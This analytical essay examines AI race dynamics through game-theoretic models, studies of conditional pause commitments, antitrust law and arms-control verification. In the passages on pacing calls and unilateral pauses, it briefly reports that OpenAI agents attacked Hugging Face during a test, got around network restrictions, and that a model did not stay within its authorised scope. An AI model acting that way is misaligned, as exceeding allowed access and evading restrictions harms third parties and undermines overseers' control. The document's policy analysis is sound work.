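So far both sides have agreed on the risk. Suppose instead that Alder puts it at 40% and Birch at 10%. Birch thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and races whatever Alder does. Alder wants safety, but if it believes a second racer adds no danger, it races too, because it knows Birch will race. If it believes a second racer would raise the risk to 80%, it holds back, and Birch races for the prize alone, at what Alder considers a 40% risk to both of them.

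Agreement about the danger isn't enough either, unless each side knows that the other agrees. Both laboratories might privately put the risk at 40% while each suspects that the other puts it at 10%. If Alder thinks Birch's estimate is probably the lower one, Alder will race. Birch could announce that it is worried, but a laboratory that planned to race might say the same to mislead its rival, so the announcement alone proves little.

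A lead further complicates the decision to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, defined here as an AI system that greatly outperforms humans in almost every economically important field. Racing makes a state faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the system. The model sets the benefit of a safe win at 1 and measures the harm of losing control, C, on the same scale.

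For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little randomness, the formulas give two thresholds for C, at about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race whatever the other does. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 each pauses even if the other races. Both thresholds fall as the contest becomes less winner-takes-all, reaching about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win.

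Now suppose one state has a lead big enough that it would win 88% of the time if both chose the same policy, and C is 2. The leader pauses even if the follower races, because it will probably win anyway and has more to fear from an accident. The follower races even if the leader pauses, because racing is its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". This result suggests that an agreement may need to offer more to the party behind than to the one in front. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, the follower in a joint slowdown races until it catches up.

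Roussel and colleagues assume both states know the value of C, and they leave differing beliefs about it to future work. This is a serious gap, because a follower who thinks C is 1 and a leader who thinks it is 10 would struggle to agree on what a pause is worth.

### Adding promises and punishments

So far, Alder and Birch have been unable to make promises to each other. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, add promises to a simulated race. In each round, a developer plays either SAFE, which moves it forward one step but reduces its payoff, or UNSAFE, which moves it 1.5 steps without reducing its payoff. The developers share a small benefit every round, and whoever finishes first wins a very large prize. A developer that played UNSAFE may then lose all its gains in a disaster that harms nobody else.

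In this evolutionary model, a hundred players meet in pairs. They tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own and occasionally try one at random, rather than reasoning about each other. The researchers then work out which strategies the population uses most in the long run.

Without promises or punishments, the players' behavior depends on the level of risk. Below about 33%, they race (play UNSAFE), which is also best for the group because faster progress outweighs the losses. Above about 78%, they play SAFE, which is again best for the group. In between, the group would do better if everyone played SAFE, but the players end up racing. On these payoffs, this middle range is a prisoner's dilemma up to about 67% and an assurance game above that. The players race even in the assurance game, because racing is the better choice for a player who thinks its partner is equally likely to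 race or play SAFE.

A regulator could punish every UNSAFE move. This can help in the middle range of risk, but if punishment is effective and takes few resources, it also stops players from taking risks below 33% that would have benefited the group. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. To avoid it, the regulator would have to know the risk in advance, which is rarely possible with a new technology.

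In Han and colleagues' model, two developers can agree before the race to play SAFE throughout. The agreement takes effect only if both accept, and committing lowers a developer's payoff in every round. A developer who refuses can race without penalty, because only those who promise and then cheat face punishment. The model also includes players who promise in order to cheat, and players who keep their promise but leave the punishing to others.

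Under peer punishment, the honest partner slows the cheat from 1.5 steps a round to 0.5, but it also loses some of its own speed. Its speed drops from 1 to 0.7 in the favourable case and to 0 in the unfavourable case. Under institutional punishment, an outside body such as the EU slows the cheat, and the honest partner loses no speed.

When players can make promises and the risk is below 33%, those who openly refuse to commit and then race do best. Nobody punishes them for racing, so over-regulation largely disappears. In the lower part of the middle risk range, the most successful players promise to hold back, keep their word and punish those who break theirs. They do better than the open racers because they race against anyone who won't commit, which removes the advantage of refusing. At higher risks, players hold back without a promise, so commitments add little.

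Commitments work less well when punishment is weak or sets the punisher back too far. If punishers have to stop completely, some players who promise and then cheat survive. If an institution sets a cheat back by only half a step, the cheat still moves as fast as an honest player but without the burden of safety precautions, and the improvement in the middle range is smaller.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, found no increase in safety when a player started with SAFE and then copied its partner's last move, a strategy that supports cooperation in many repeated games. This is presumably because such a player loses half a step in the first round, and the prize goes to whoever finishes first. They also found that rewarding SAFE partners, for example by sharing knowledge or staff, could avoid over-regulation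 in several cases.

Simulations like these can show which strategies do well under stated assumptions and how the result changes with those assumptions, but not how risky frontier AI is. Even the boundaries of the middle range depend on the assumed speed of 1.5. If racing were only 10% faster than playing SAFE, the range would run from about 9% to 70%.

The assumption that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it also matters a great deal. It fits a product failure that ruins the maker. But if the disaster could be a pandemic or a loss of control, a developer that openly refused to promise would endanger everyone, and leaving it unpunished would look much less attractive. Players in the model also always see when a partner has cheated. They learn by copying others over many races, whereas a frontier developer may face the decisive choice only once.

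In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a similar game online. Pairs raced for a prize of 100 without knowing which round would be the last. The winner could lose everything, and the chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

People did not play Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, though the researchers had predicted they would. People's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either, but a rival's last move did. Among players who had just played Safe and were level with their rival, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks, but this finding was borderline and depended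 on which factors the researchers included.

The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need testing in a new study. The rules of the race may also explain why a higher maximum risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, playing Unsafe once against a partner who always played Safe would win the whole prize with only a 10% chance of losing everything. Playing Unsafe occasionally therefore carried little risk, and the partner's natural response was to do the same.

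Language models are a poor substitute for people in such studies. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same race and found that a model could recall the rules well but lose track of the score or miscalculate its expected payoff. Changing the required answer format could also change the models' later moves, even though the game stayed the same.

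### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that governments deciding whether to race to superintelligence are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. Their title refers to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, because some people want the United States to treat superintelligence the same way. Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind that proposal and try to show that they make the race self-defeating:

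1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. The gain has to come suddenly, or rivals could match it or interrupt it, and it has to overcome their nuclear deterrents.
2. Governments know this, act rationally and put their own survival first.
3. Rivals will therefore see a superintelligence project as a threat to their existence, and may attack it or steal its results.
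4. If the project survives, its makers may lose control of it. Losing a system that can defeat whole armies would be catastrophic, and a sudden leap in capability leaves little time to develop controls.
5. If they keep control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions. An American victory could then end the democracy it was meant to defend.
6. Each government should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and should race only if it expects others to race.

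In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, read as their argument requires, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. This is why Katzke and Futerman believe an agreement could survive even if verification is far from perfect.

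The argument works against someone who wants to race because superintelligence would be all-powerful, but it applies much less to a government that expects AI to bring gradual military and economic gains. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. So a government could agree with every step of the argument and still fund ever larger models, as long as it thought superintelligence was some way off.

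The danger of attack depends on how rivals respond to a coming shift in power, and their response is hard to forecast. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on Katzke and Futerman, also expects a race to make war over Taiwan more likely. But it concludes that the effect of superintelligent systems on international relations seems very hard to predict.

The danger to democracy is a drawback for the country, but the people deciding whether to race may not see it as one. A leader who expects to be among the few controlling the system could see the concentration of power as a benefit.

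The assumption that governments put survival first can also weaken the case for restraint. Katzke and Futerman treat being at a rival's mercy as a worst case, equal to human extinction. In the earlier example, Alder lost 40 on average by holding back against a racer, because it lost 100 in a disaster and nothing if Birch simply won. If Alder counts a Birch victory as a loss of 100 as well, it is certain to lose 100 by holding back. If it races, it loses 80 on average, even with an 80% chance of disaster, because it still has a 10% chance of winning. Restraint was Alder's best choice whatever Birch did, but now Alder does better to race if Birch races. For governments that fear defeat as much as extinction, the situation is at best an assurance game, in which restraint depends on trusting the rival to hold back too.

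The argument depends most on governments sharing the belief that superintelligence is dangerous. Katzke and Futerman suggest that any "non-negligible" chance of disaster would make both sides prefer not to build it. But one of their own examples shows a government going ahead despite a risk that most people would consider enormous. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control at 10%. It thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, leaving the United States either facing an uncontrolled system or at China's mercy. The United States goes ahead because 10% is the lower risk.

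An agreement could help by lowering Washington's 20% estimate of the chance that China has a secret project. If inspections brought that estimate down to 5%, Washington would do better to stop. But if it put the risk of losing control at 2% instead of 10%, even a 5% chance of a secret project would be too high for stopping to make sense. The less a government fears the technology, the more certain it has to be that its rival has no secret project, so loose verification is enough only among governments that are already very frightened.

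Racing can also raise the 20%. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that advocates of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, but object that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. If Beijing is undecided, an American crash programme justified by Chinese competition could cause that competition.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for a worldwide ban, goes further. A page on its website, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, argues that no country that understood the threat would want to defect, because building superintelligence would be suicide. The page concedes that a government might be reckless enough to try if it expected a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. In the example of Alder and Birch, a laboratory that held those beliefs and whose rival was holding back would hold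 back too only if it considered the disaster more than nine times as bad as the prize was good. That is a reasonable view of human extinction, but some leaders will not hold it, especially those who think the 5% is exaggerated.

There is some evidence that concern has grown. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, with more than 30,000 signatures, and a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity. They also cite President Biden's executive order, the Bletchley summit and the new AI safety institutes as signs that governments had begun to respond, though the order and the summits' focus on safety did not last. A government can also fund a safety institute because it wants to race more carefully. In the model, two evenly matched states would agree to pause only if they thought losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be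 good. None of this evidence shows whether the US or Chinese government believes that.

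## Promises that depend on what others do

A developer that refuses to slow down alone may still promise to slow down if its rivals do. Such a promise is a conditional commitment, which takes effect only if specified parties do the same or a specified event occurs. For example, a developer called Alder might promise to pause as soon as its rival Birch does. Alder might instead promise to pause as soon as its own model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. That trigger is a model's capability rather than a rival's action, so Alder would have to pause even if Birch did not.

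A promise that depends on rivals protects Alder from falling behind, but it never takes effect if no rival acts, however dangerous the models become. If the promise depends on capabilities instead, it takes effect when the danger appears, but Alder may have to stop while its rivals continue. Some proposals therefore combine the two triggers, so that a dangerous result in one laboratory stops work in all of them.

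### Why a condition can help

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where the risk of disaster was 10%, Alder and Birch each expected 50 if both held back and 35 if both raced. If only one raced, it expected 80 and the other expected to lose 10. Suppose Alder promises to hold back whatever happens. Birch's best reply is to race, which leaves Alder with an expected loss of 10. Alder expects this reply, so it makes no promise. Birch reasons the same way, and both race.

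Now suppose Alder and Birch can each sign a promise to hold back that takes effect only if both sign. If Birch signs, Alder gets 50 by signing and 35 by refusing. If Birch refuses, Alder gets 35 either way, because its promise never takes effect. As long as both keep their word, signing can gain Alder 15 and can't leave it worse off.

That last condition matters because Birch could otherwise sign, wait for Alder to slow down and then race for a payoff of 80 instead of 50. A conditional promise gives both laboratories a reason to sign, but they still need a reason to comply, such as inspections or penalties. When the risk was 40%, the laboratories were in an assurance game. Racing against a partner that held back was worth only 20, so two signatures might be enough without enforcement.

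The US National Popular Vote compact puts a conditional promise into law. Americans choose their president through 538 electors, and nearly every state gives all its electors to the winner of its own vote, so a candidate can win the most votes nationwide and lose. A state could give its electors to the national winner instead, but if it did so alone, it might only help a candidate its own residents had rejected. Members of the compact have agreed to switch together once they hold at least 270 electors, a majority. By the start of 2025, seventeen states and the District of Columbia had joined, with a total of 209 electors, so all of them were still using their old rules.

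The agreement also limits the opportunity to cheat by preventing a state from waiting for the election results and then taking its electors back. A member can leave, but a withdrawal in the last six months of a presidential term, which include the election, takes effect only after the next president has qualified for office.

The weakness of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact is that a state gives up nothing by joining until the threshold is reached, so a signature is weak evidence of what the state would accept in practice. Making the promise conditional also gives no reason to join to a state that prefers the present system to a national vote. Similarly, a developer that would rather race than see everyone pause has no reason to sign, however carefully the promise protects it.

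### How many have to take part

With more than two developers, each has to decide how many others must take part before it will. Suppose Alder and Birch will each pause if at least three of five developers take part, counting themselves. Cedar and Dogwood each need four, and Elm needs all five. If all five sign, every developer's condition is met.

If only Elm refuses, the other four still pause, because none of them needs more than four participants. If only Cedar refuses, four developers are again left, but Elm needs five and drops out. That leaves three, so Dogwood, which needs four, drops out too. Only Alder and Birch remain, and each needs three, so the agreement collapses.

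A small concession could prevent the collapse. If Elm settled for four participants, all four remaining developers would stay after Cedar's refusal. If Dogwood settled for three, Elm would still leave, but Alder, Birch and Dogwood would carry on. Dogwood might privately be willing to accept three but publicly insist on four to put pressure on Cedar, which is risky because Cedar might refuse anyway.

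The five developers also need a way to start. Even the least demanding will pause only if two others do, so if each waits to see the others stop, none will. Signing a joint agreement that takes effect for everyone at once solves this.

If an agreement takes effect once enough developers join, counting them equally makes little sense when one is far ahead. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it covered. An AI agreement could similarly take effect only once its members together held a certain share of the world's advanced chips. Requiring everyone to join is riskier. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never taken effect because it needs ratification by 44 named states, including the United States and China, and some of them have not ratified it.

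### What developers have promised

Developers' own conditional promises have been much vaguer than "at least four of five". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned", safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The charter suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

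This promise depends on a rival being close to success rather than on the rival holding back. If rivals believed it, it could remove some of the pressure near the end of a race, because a careful leader would know that OpenAI would join it rather than try to overtake it. But OpenAI would decide whether the leader was careful enough, shared its values and was likely to succeed. Two companies that each thought the other reckless could both adopt the clause and keep racing without breaking it.

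OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets safeguards for its most capable models. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

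There is a reasonable argument for letting a developer relax its safety commitments after a rival releases a dangerous model. If the rival's model already helps people carry out cyberattacks, keeping a similar one off the market may protect few people. But such a clause lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. If several companies adopt it, a single careless release allows all of them to relax their commitments.

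The commitments in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally depended mainly on its own models' capabilities. The company pledged to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change fits the models in the last section, where a leader has room to pause and a follower often doesn't. It also means the promise is weakest in a close race. If five developers adopted it and none thought itself significantly ahead, all five could keep training models they considered dangerous without breaking the promise.

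In June 2026, Anthropic made a different promise in *When AI builds itself*. It said it expected to slow down or pause for a time if its leading rivals did so too and could prove it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, sets out what Anthropic said a meaningful pause would require. Several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to check that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

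Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, dismisses this as a pledge that Anthropic will never have to keep, because at least one rival will always refuse. That would be true if Anthropic, like Elm, needed everyone to take part, but it asked for "multiple" laboratories, which could mean three or ten. If Anthropic gave a number or named the laboratories, outsiders could tell whether the others had done enough for the promise to take effect.

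### The calls for a slower pace

In late July 2026, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter stated that the world did not yet have those tools (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included Amodei.

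The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. People who disagreed about how soon to slow down could therefore sign it together. The letter is good evidence that many people inside the companies wanted the option to slow down, but a signatory could want that option and still believe that nobody should use it for years.

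On 3 September, five state legislators who had sponsored the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois called on all frontier laboratories to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The companies would negotiate it jointly, and independent third parties would verify it. The legislators presented it as an addition to government action, which they expected to be slower than the technology.

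Nine days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 he thought that had changed. AI was speeding up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face during a test. He proposed three steps:

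- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

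Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone, and Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same. Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. This exchange is the closest the companies came to a conditional commitment that worked, although Anthropic set no condition and OpenAI followed anyway. But evaluators don't slow a company down much, so both companies risked little by committing. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Huamani and Chan that independent auditing will remain voluntary and under company control until companies make their commitments firm and public.

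The second step is harder, partly because of China. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, or Chinese projects that have not slowed down will pull ahead. He later put that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Yet he had hoped that slowing down would give safety research "an extra year or two". By his figures, companies in democratic countries could gain a year at most, and often less, unless their lead grew or China slowed down too.

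Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, implied on 15 September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His position has some logic, because a company can stop when its own model looks dangerous without waiting for its rivals to agree. But it gives rivals little assurance about when Meta will stop next time. Whether an agreement could survive without Meta depends on how many participants the others require.

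David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, everyone would know they had only wanted favourable regulation. But in a prisoner's dilemma, refusing to go first would reveal much less about their motives than Sacks claimed.

By the end of November the companies' requests had become more specific. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios report, describes a memo in which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. On the same day Amodei suggested that Congress make every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested that the government be able to block training or releases,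 because only a law could ensure that everyone complied.

Neither proposal amounted to a promise to stop if others stopped. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. In June, by contrast, the company had expected to slow down or pause if its rivals did.

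### Pauses that companies made alone

While their leaders were calling for coordination, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work on its own. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning, or training by reward, that prepares its latest models for release. It delayed its largest planned such run until 28 August. In September, after one of its agents got around network restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

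Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests in August and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It then delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's account, in which the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and give Anthropic time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

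Both companies accepted some delay without a promise from anyone else, which is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that nobody can slow down alone. However, OpenAI's pauses followed serious incidents, and a company that can't control its own agents has selfish reasons to stop, since carrying on might lead to lawsuits, angry customers or government intervention. Anthropic's pretraining delay is better evidence of willingness to slow down, since Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it.

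It is hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original start date for training and won't see when it begins. But the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement can bring legal trouble, so even this sceptical commentator believes there was some delay. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including two new models on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay, but index funds also had to buy them that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

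A second Anthropic measure gives a rough idea of what the company would do only if others did too. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on everyone. If both figures reflect how long Anthropic thinks it can wait, it would accept another 46 to 76 days provided its rivals did too. But the figures could be bargaining positions, and the company itself decides which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day rule.

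None of these pauses created a lasting joint duty. Each company chose when to stop and could choose when to start again, and no rival had a right to object. OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident in its safeguards, but that was still OpenAI's decision. Anthropic could have begun pretraining after three weeks instead of six without breaking any promise to OpenAI, and OpenAI had no duty to wait alongside Anthropic.

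### The antitrust obstacle

A joint promise to slow down may also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they condemn some types whatever the justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead explains that a coordinated pause could fall into this category, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

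Even under the rule of reason, a judge might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Frontier AI may be different, as Felstead accepts, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. But a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

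Antitrust law therefore leaves developers with an awkward choice. If Alder pauses by itself, it makes no agreement and runs little antitrust risk, but Birch can overtake it. If Alder and Birch promise each other to pause, with inspectors and penalties for cheating, each has good reason to trust the other, but the same promises, inspections and penalties would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what it required.

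A lawsuit soon tested whether even public statements could count as an agreement. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. The plaintiffs cite no internal documents and don't claim that the safety concerns were false.

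The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's earlier statement that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, which they present as proof that he knew the legal risk. Altman then said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption, and his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. In November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That procedural decision doesn't show whether the companies broke the law.

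The plaintiffs may well lose, since agreeing that slower progress would be good is very different from agreeing to delay a product. But if their theory succeeded, it would be particularly dangerous for conditional promises. Announcing "we will pause for three months if two rivals do" would look much more like making an offer than simply pausing would.

Officials have suggested that the companies exaggerate the problem. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety collaboration. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet with any frontier lab that has a concern and alluded to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats. Mondaq notes that the statement covered information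 such as signs of an attack and defenses against it, and doesn't necessarily settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

The government could give companies more certainty in several ways:

- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could publish guidance on when they would judge a safety pause by the rule of reason. They opened a joint inquiry into collaborations between competitors in February 2026. Anthropic had already asked for guidance on safety coordination, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes.
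- Companies could submit a specific plan to the Justice Department for a business review, in which it states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan.
- Congress could exempt narrowly defined safety agreements from antitrust law.
- Congress could itself require developers to stop at specified danger points.

Guidance and business reviews are quick, but they would not protect companies from every lawsuit. Felstead notes that state attorneys general aren't bound by federal decisions about which cases to bring, and customers can sue as well. The state legislators' call for a pacing framework gives the companies no immunity either, because it is not a law.

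An exemption would give more protection, but it has powerful opponents. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a small group of companies would write the rules under a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and argue that safety talks can go ahead without it. Rules that favour established companies are a real danger, and a narrow exemption would need limits on what rivals could discuss. For example, it might cover a pause on a model that failed a biological weapons test but would exclude talks about prices or customers.

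Felstead considers a legal requirement the least likely solution to be adopted soon but the cleanest, because a company that stops to comply with the law has not conspired with anyone.

### Two ways to organise a conditional pause

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing, which Felstead describes. Under this scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a developer finds one, it pauses work on that model. The other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models while researchers investigate the danger and look for ways to reduce it. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

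The scheme reduces the penalty for honestly reporting a bad test result. Suppose Alder is two months ahead of Birch and finds a danger that takes three months to fix. If Alder pauses alone, Birch ends up a month ahead. If both pause for three months, Alder keeps its two-month lead. But this depends on what counts as a similar model. If Birch can persuade everyone that its model is different, it carries on, and Alder will be more reluctant to report the next danger it finds.

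Alaga and Schuett describe several versions, with very different legal risks:

| Version of coordinated pausing | Who makes or imposes the commitment | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself under public pressure | Low |
| Formal agreement | The developers promise one another to pause | High |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Lower than a formal agreement, but still uncertain |
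| Legal requirement | The government orders developers to test and pause | Little, because developers are obeying the law |

The shared auditor is meant to keep some of the benefits of a joint promise without a contract between rivals. Felstead finds it more defensible than a formal agreement, but warns that one developer's failed test would still reduce another's output. The auditor would also need enough independence to stop several of its largest clients at once.

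Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would bind governments. It is conditional because AI safety institutes could order a pause only if audits of developers above a compute threshold showed unacceptable risks. Scholefield and colleagues also review proposals that include an outright ban, such as one on training above 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

Governments that disagree about the danger may find it easier to sign a promise to pause only if testers find an unacceptable risk. Suppose one government puts the chance of such a finding at 40% and another at 10%, and each would lose 20 units from a pause. The first expects to lose 8 units by signing, and the second only 2. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated can sign in the belief that it will probably never have to pause, whereas under a ban it would lose the full 20 units from the start.

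The parties could disagree again over the test results. Scholefield and colleagues cite a researcher, Righetti, who argues that a model that can't complete a dangerous task is probably safe in that respect, but one that can complete a test version isn't necessarily dangerous. A model might answer difficult biology questions and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti would like tests that leave less room for argument, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can make a weapon with the model's help. Miotti and Wasil, who drafted another treaty proposal, would require developers to provide positive evidence of safety. An unclear result would let work continue under Righetti's approach but stop it under theirs, so the treaty would have to settle who bears the burden of proof before anyone ran the tests.

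Coordinated pausing could start sooner than a treaty, since a few companies and an auditor could set it up without waiting for dozens of parliaments. But it would be easier to abandon, and a voluntary version would leave out any company that preferred to race. A treaty could cover unwilling companies through national law and largely avoid the antitrust problem in the United States, but it would bind only the states that joined. If the institutes ordered a pause in American laboratories and China had never ratified the treaty, the United States would have to choose between obeying the order and protecting its lead. A participation threshold could prevent this by keeping the treaty from taking effect until both countries had joined, though either could then block it by staying out.

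## Checking compliance without giving away secrets

If the United States and China signed a treaty to limit AI training, each would want proof that the other was complying, but each would also worry about what foreign inspectors might learn while looking for that proof. An inspector checking whether a Chinese data centre is training a forbidden model might also find out which military projects share the building and where its defences are weak.

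Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to agreements that limit weapons is the worry that inspections will give away secrets. Two rivals could in principle save the cost of an arms race by negotiating the outcome it would lead to. The usual explanation for why they don't, that each expects the other to cheat in secret, is incomplete because a country can show that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in. It doesn't explain why so many countries refuse to do that.

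### How much openness an agreement needs

Coe and Vaynman model a state that might secretly arm and a rival that wants to prevent it. An agreement spares both of them an arms race or a war, and the rival can offer the state a share of the resources saved as a reward for complying. The state loses the reward if the rival catches it building the weapon or finds out once the weapon is finished.

Suppose the reward is worth 10. A year of secret work costs 1 and has a 20% chance of producing a weapon that would gain the state 30, so cheating gains the state 5 on average, before counting the possible loss of the reward. If the weapon isn't finished, inspectors have a chance t of discovering the work. The state's chance of losing the reward is then 20% + 80% × t, so its expected loss is 2 + 8t. Once t reaches 37.5%, the expected loss is 5 and the state no longer gains by cheating. Coe and Vaynman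 call this minimum value of t the transparency requirement.

There is also a maximum detection rate, called the security requirement, because inspectors may learn so much about the state's weaknesses that the rival would rather attack than keep the agreement. If that happens once inspections can catch more than 50% of cheating, any detection rate from 37.5% to 50% suits both sides. But if the state could work faster and had a 30% chance of finishing the weapon within a year, inspectors would need to catch about 71% of cheating. That is more than the state can safely allow, so there would be no deal.

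This conflict is called the transparency-security trade-off. In the model, if inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect inspections would expose cheating immediately, and the rival could respond just as it would have without an agreement. That may be too optimistic for AI, because a laboratory that had kept to a long pause might no longer have the staff and chips to respond.

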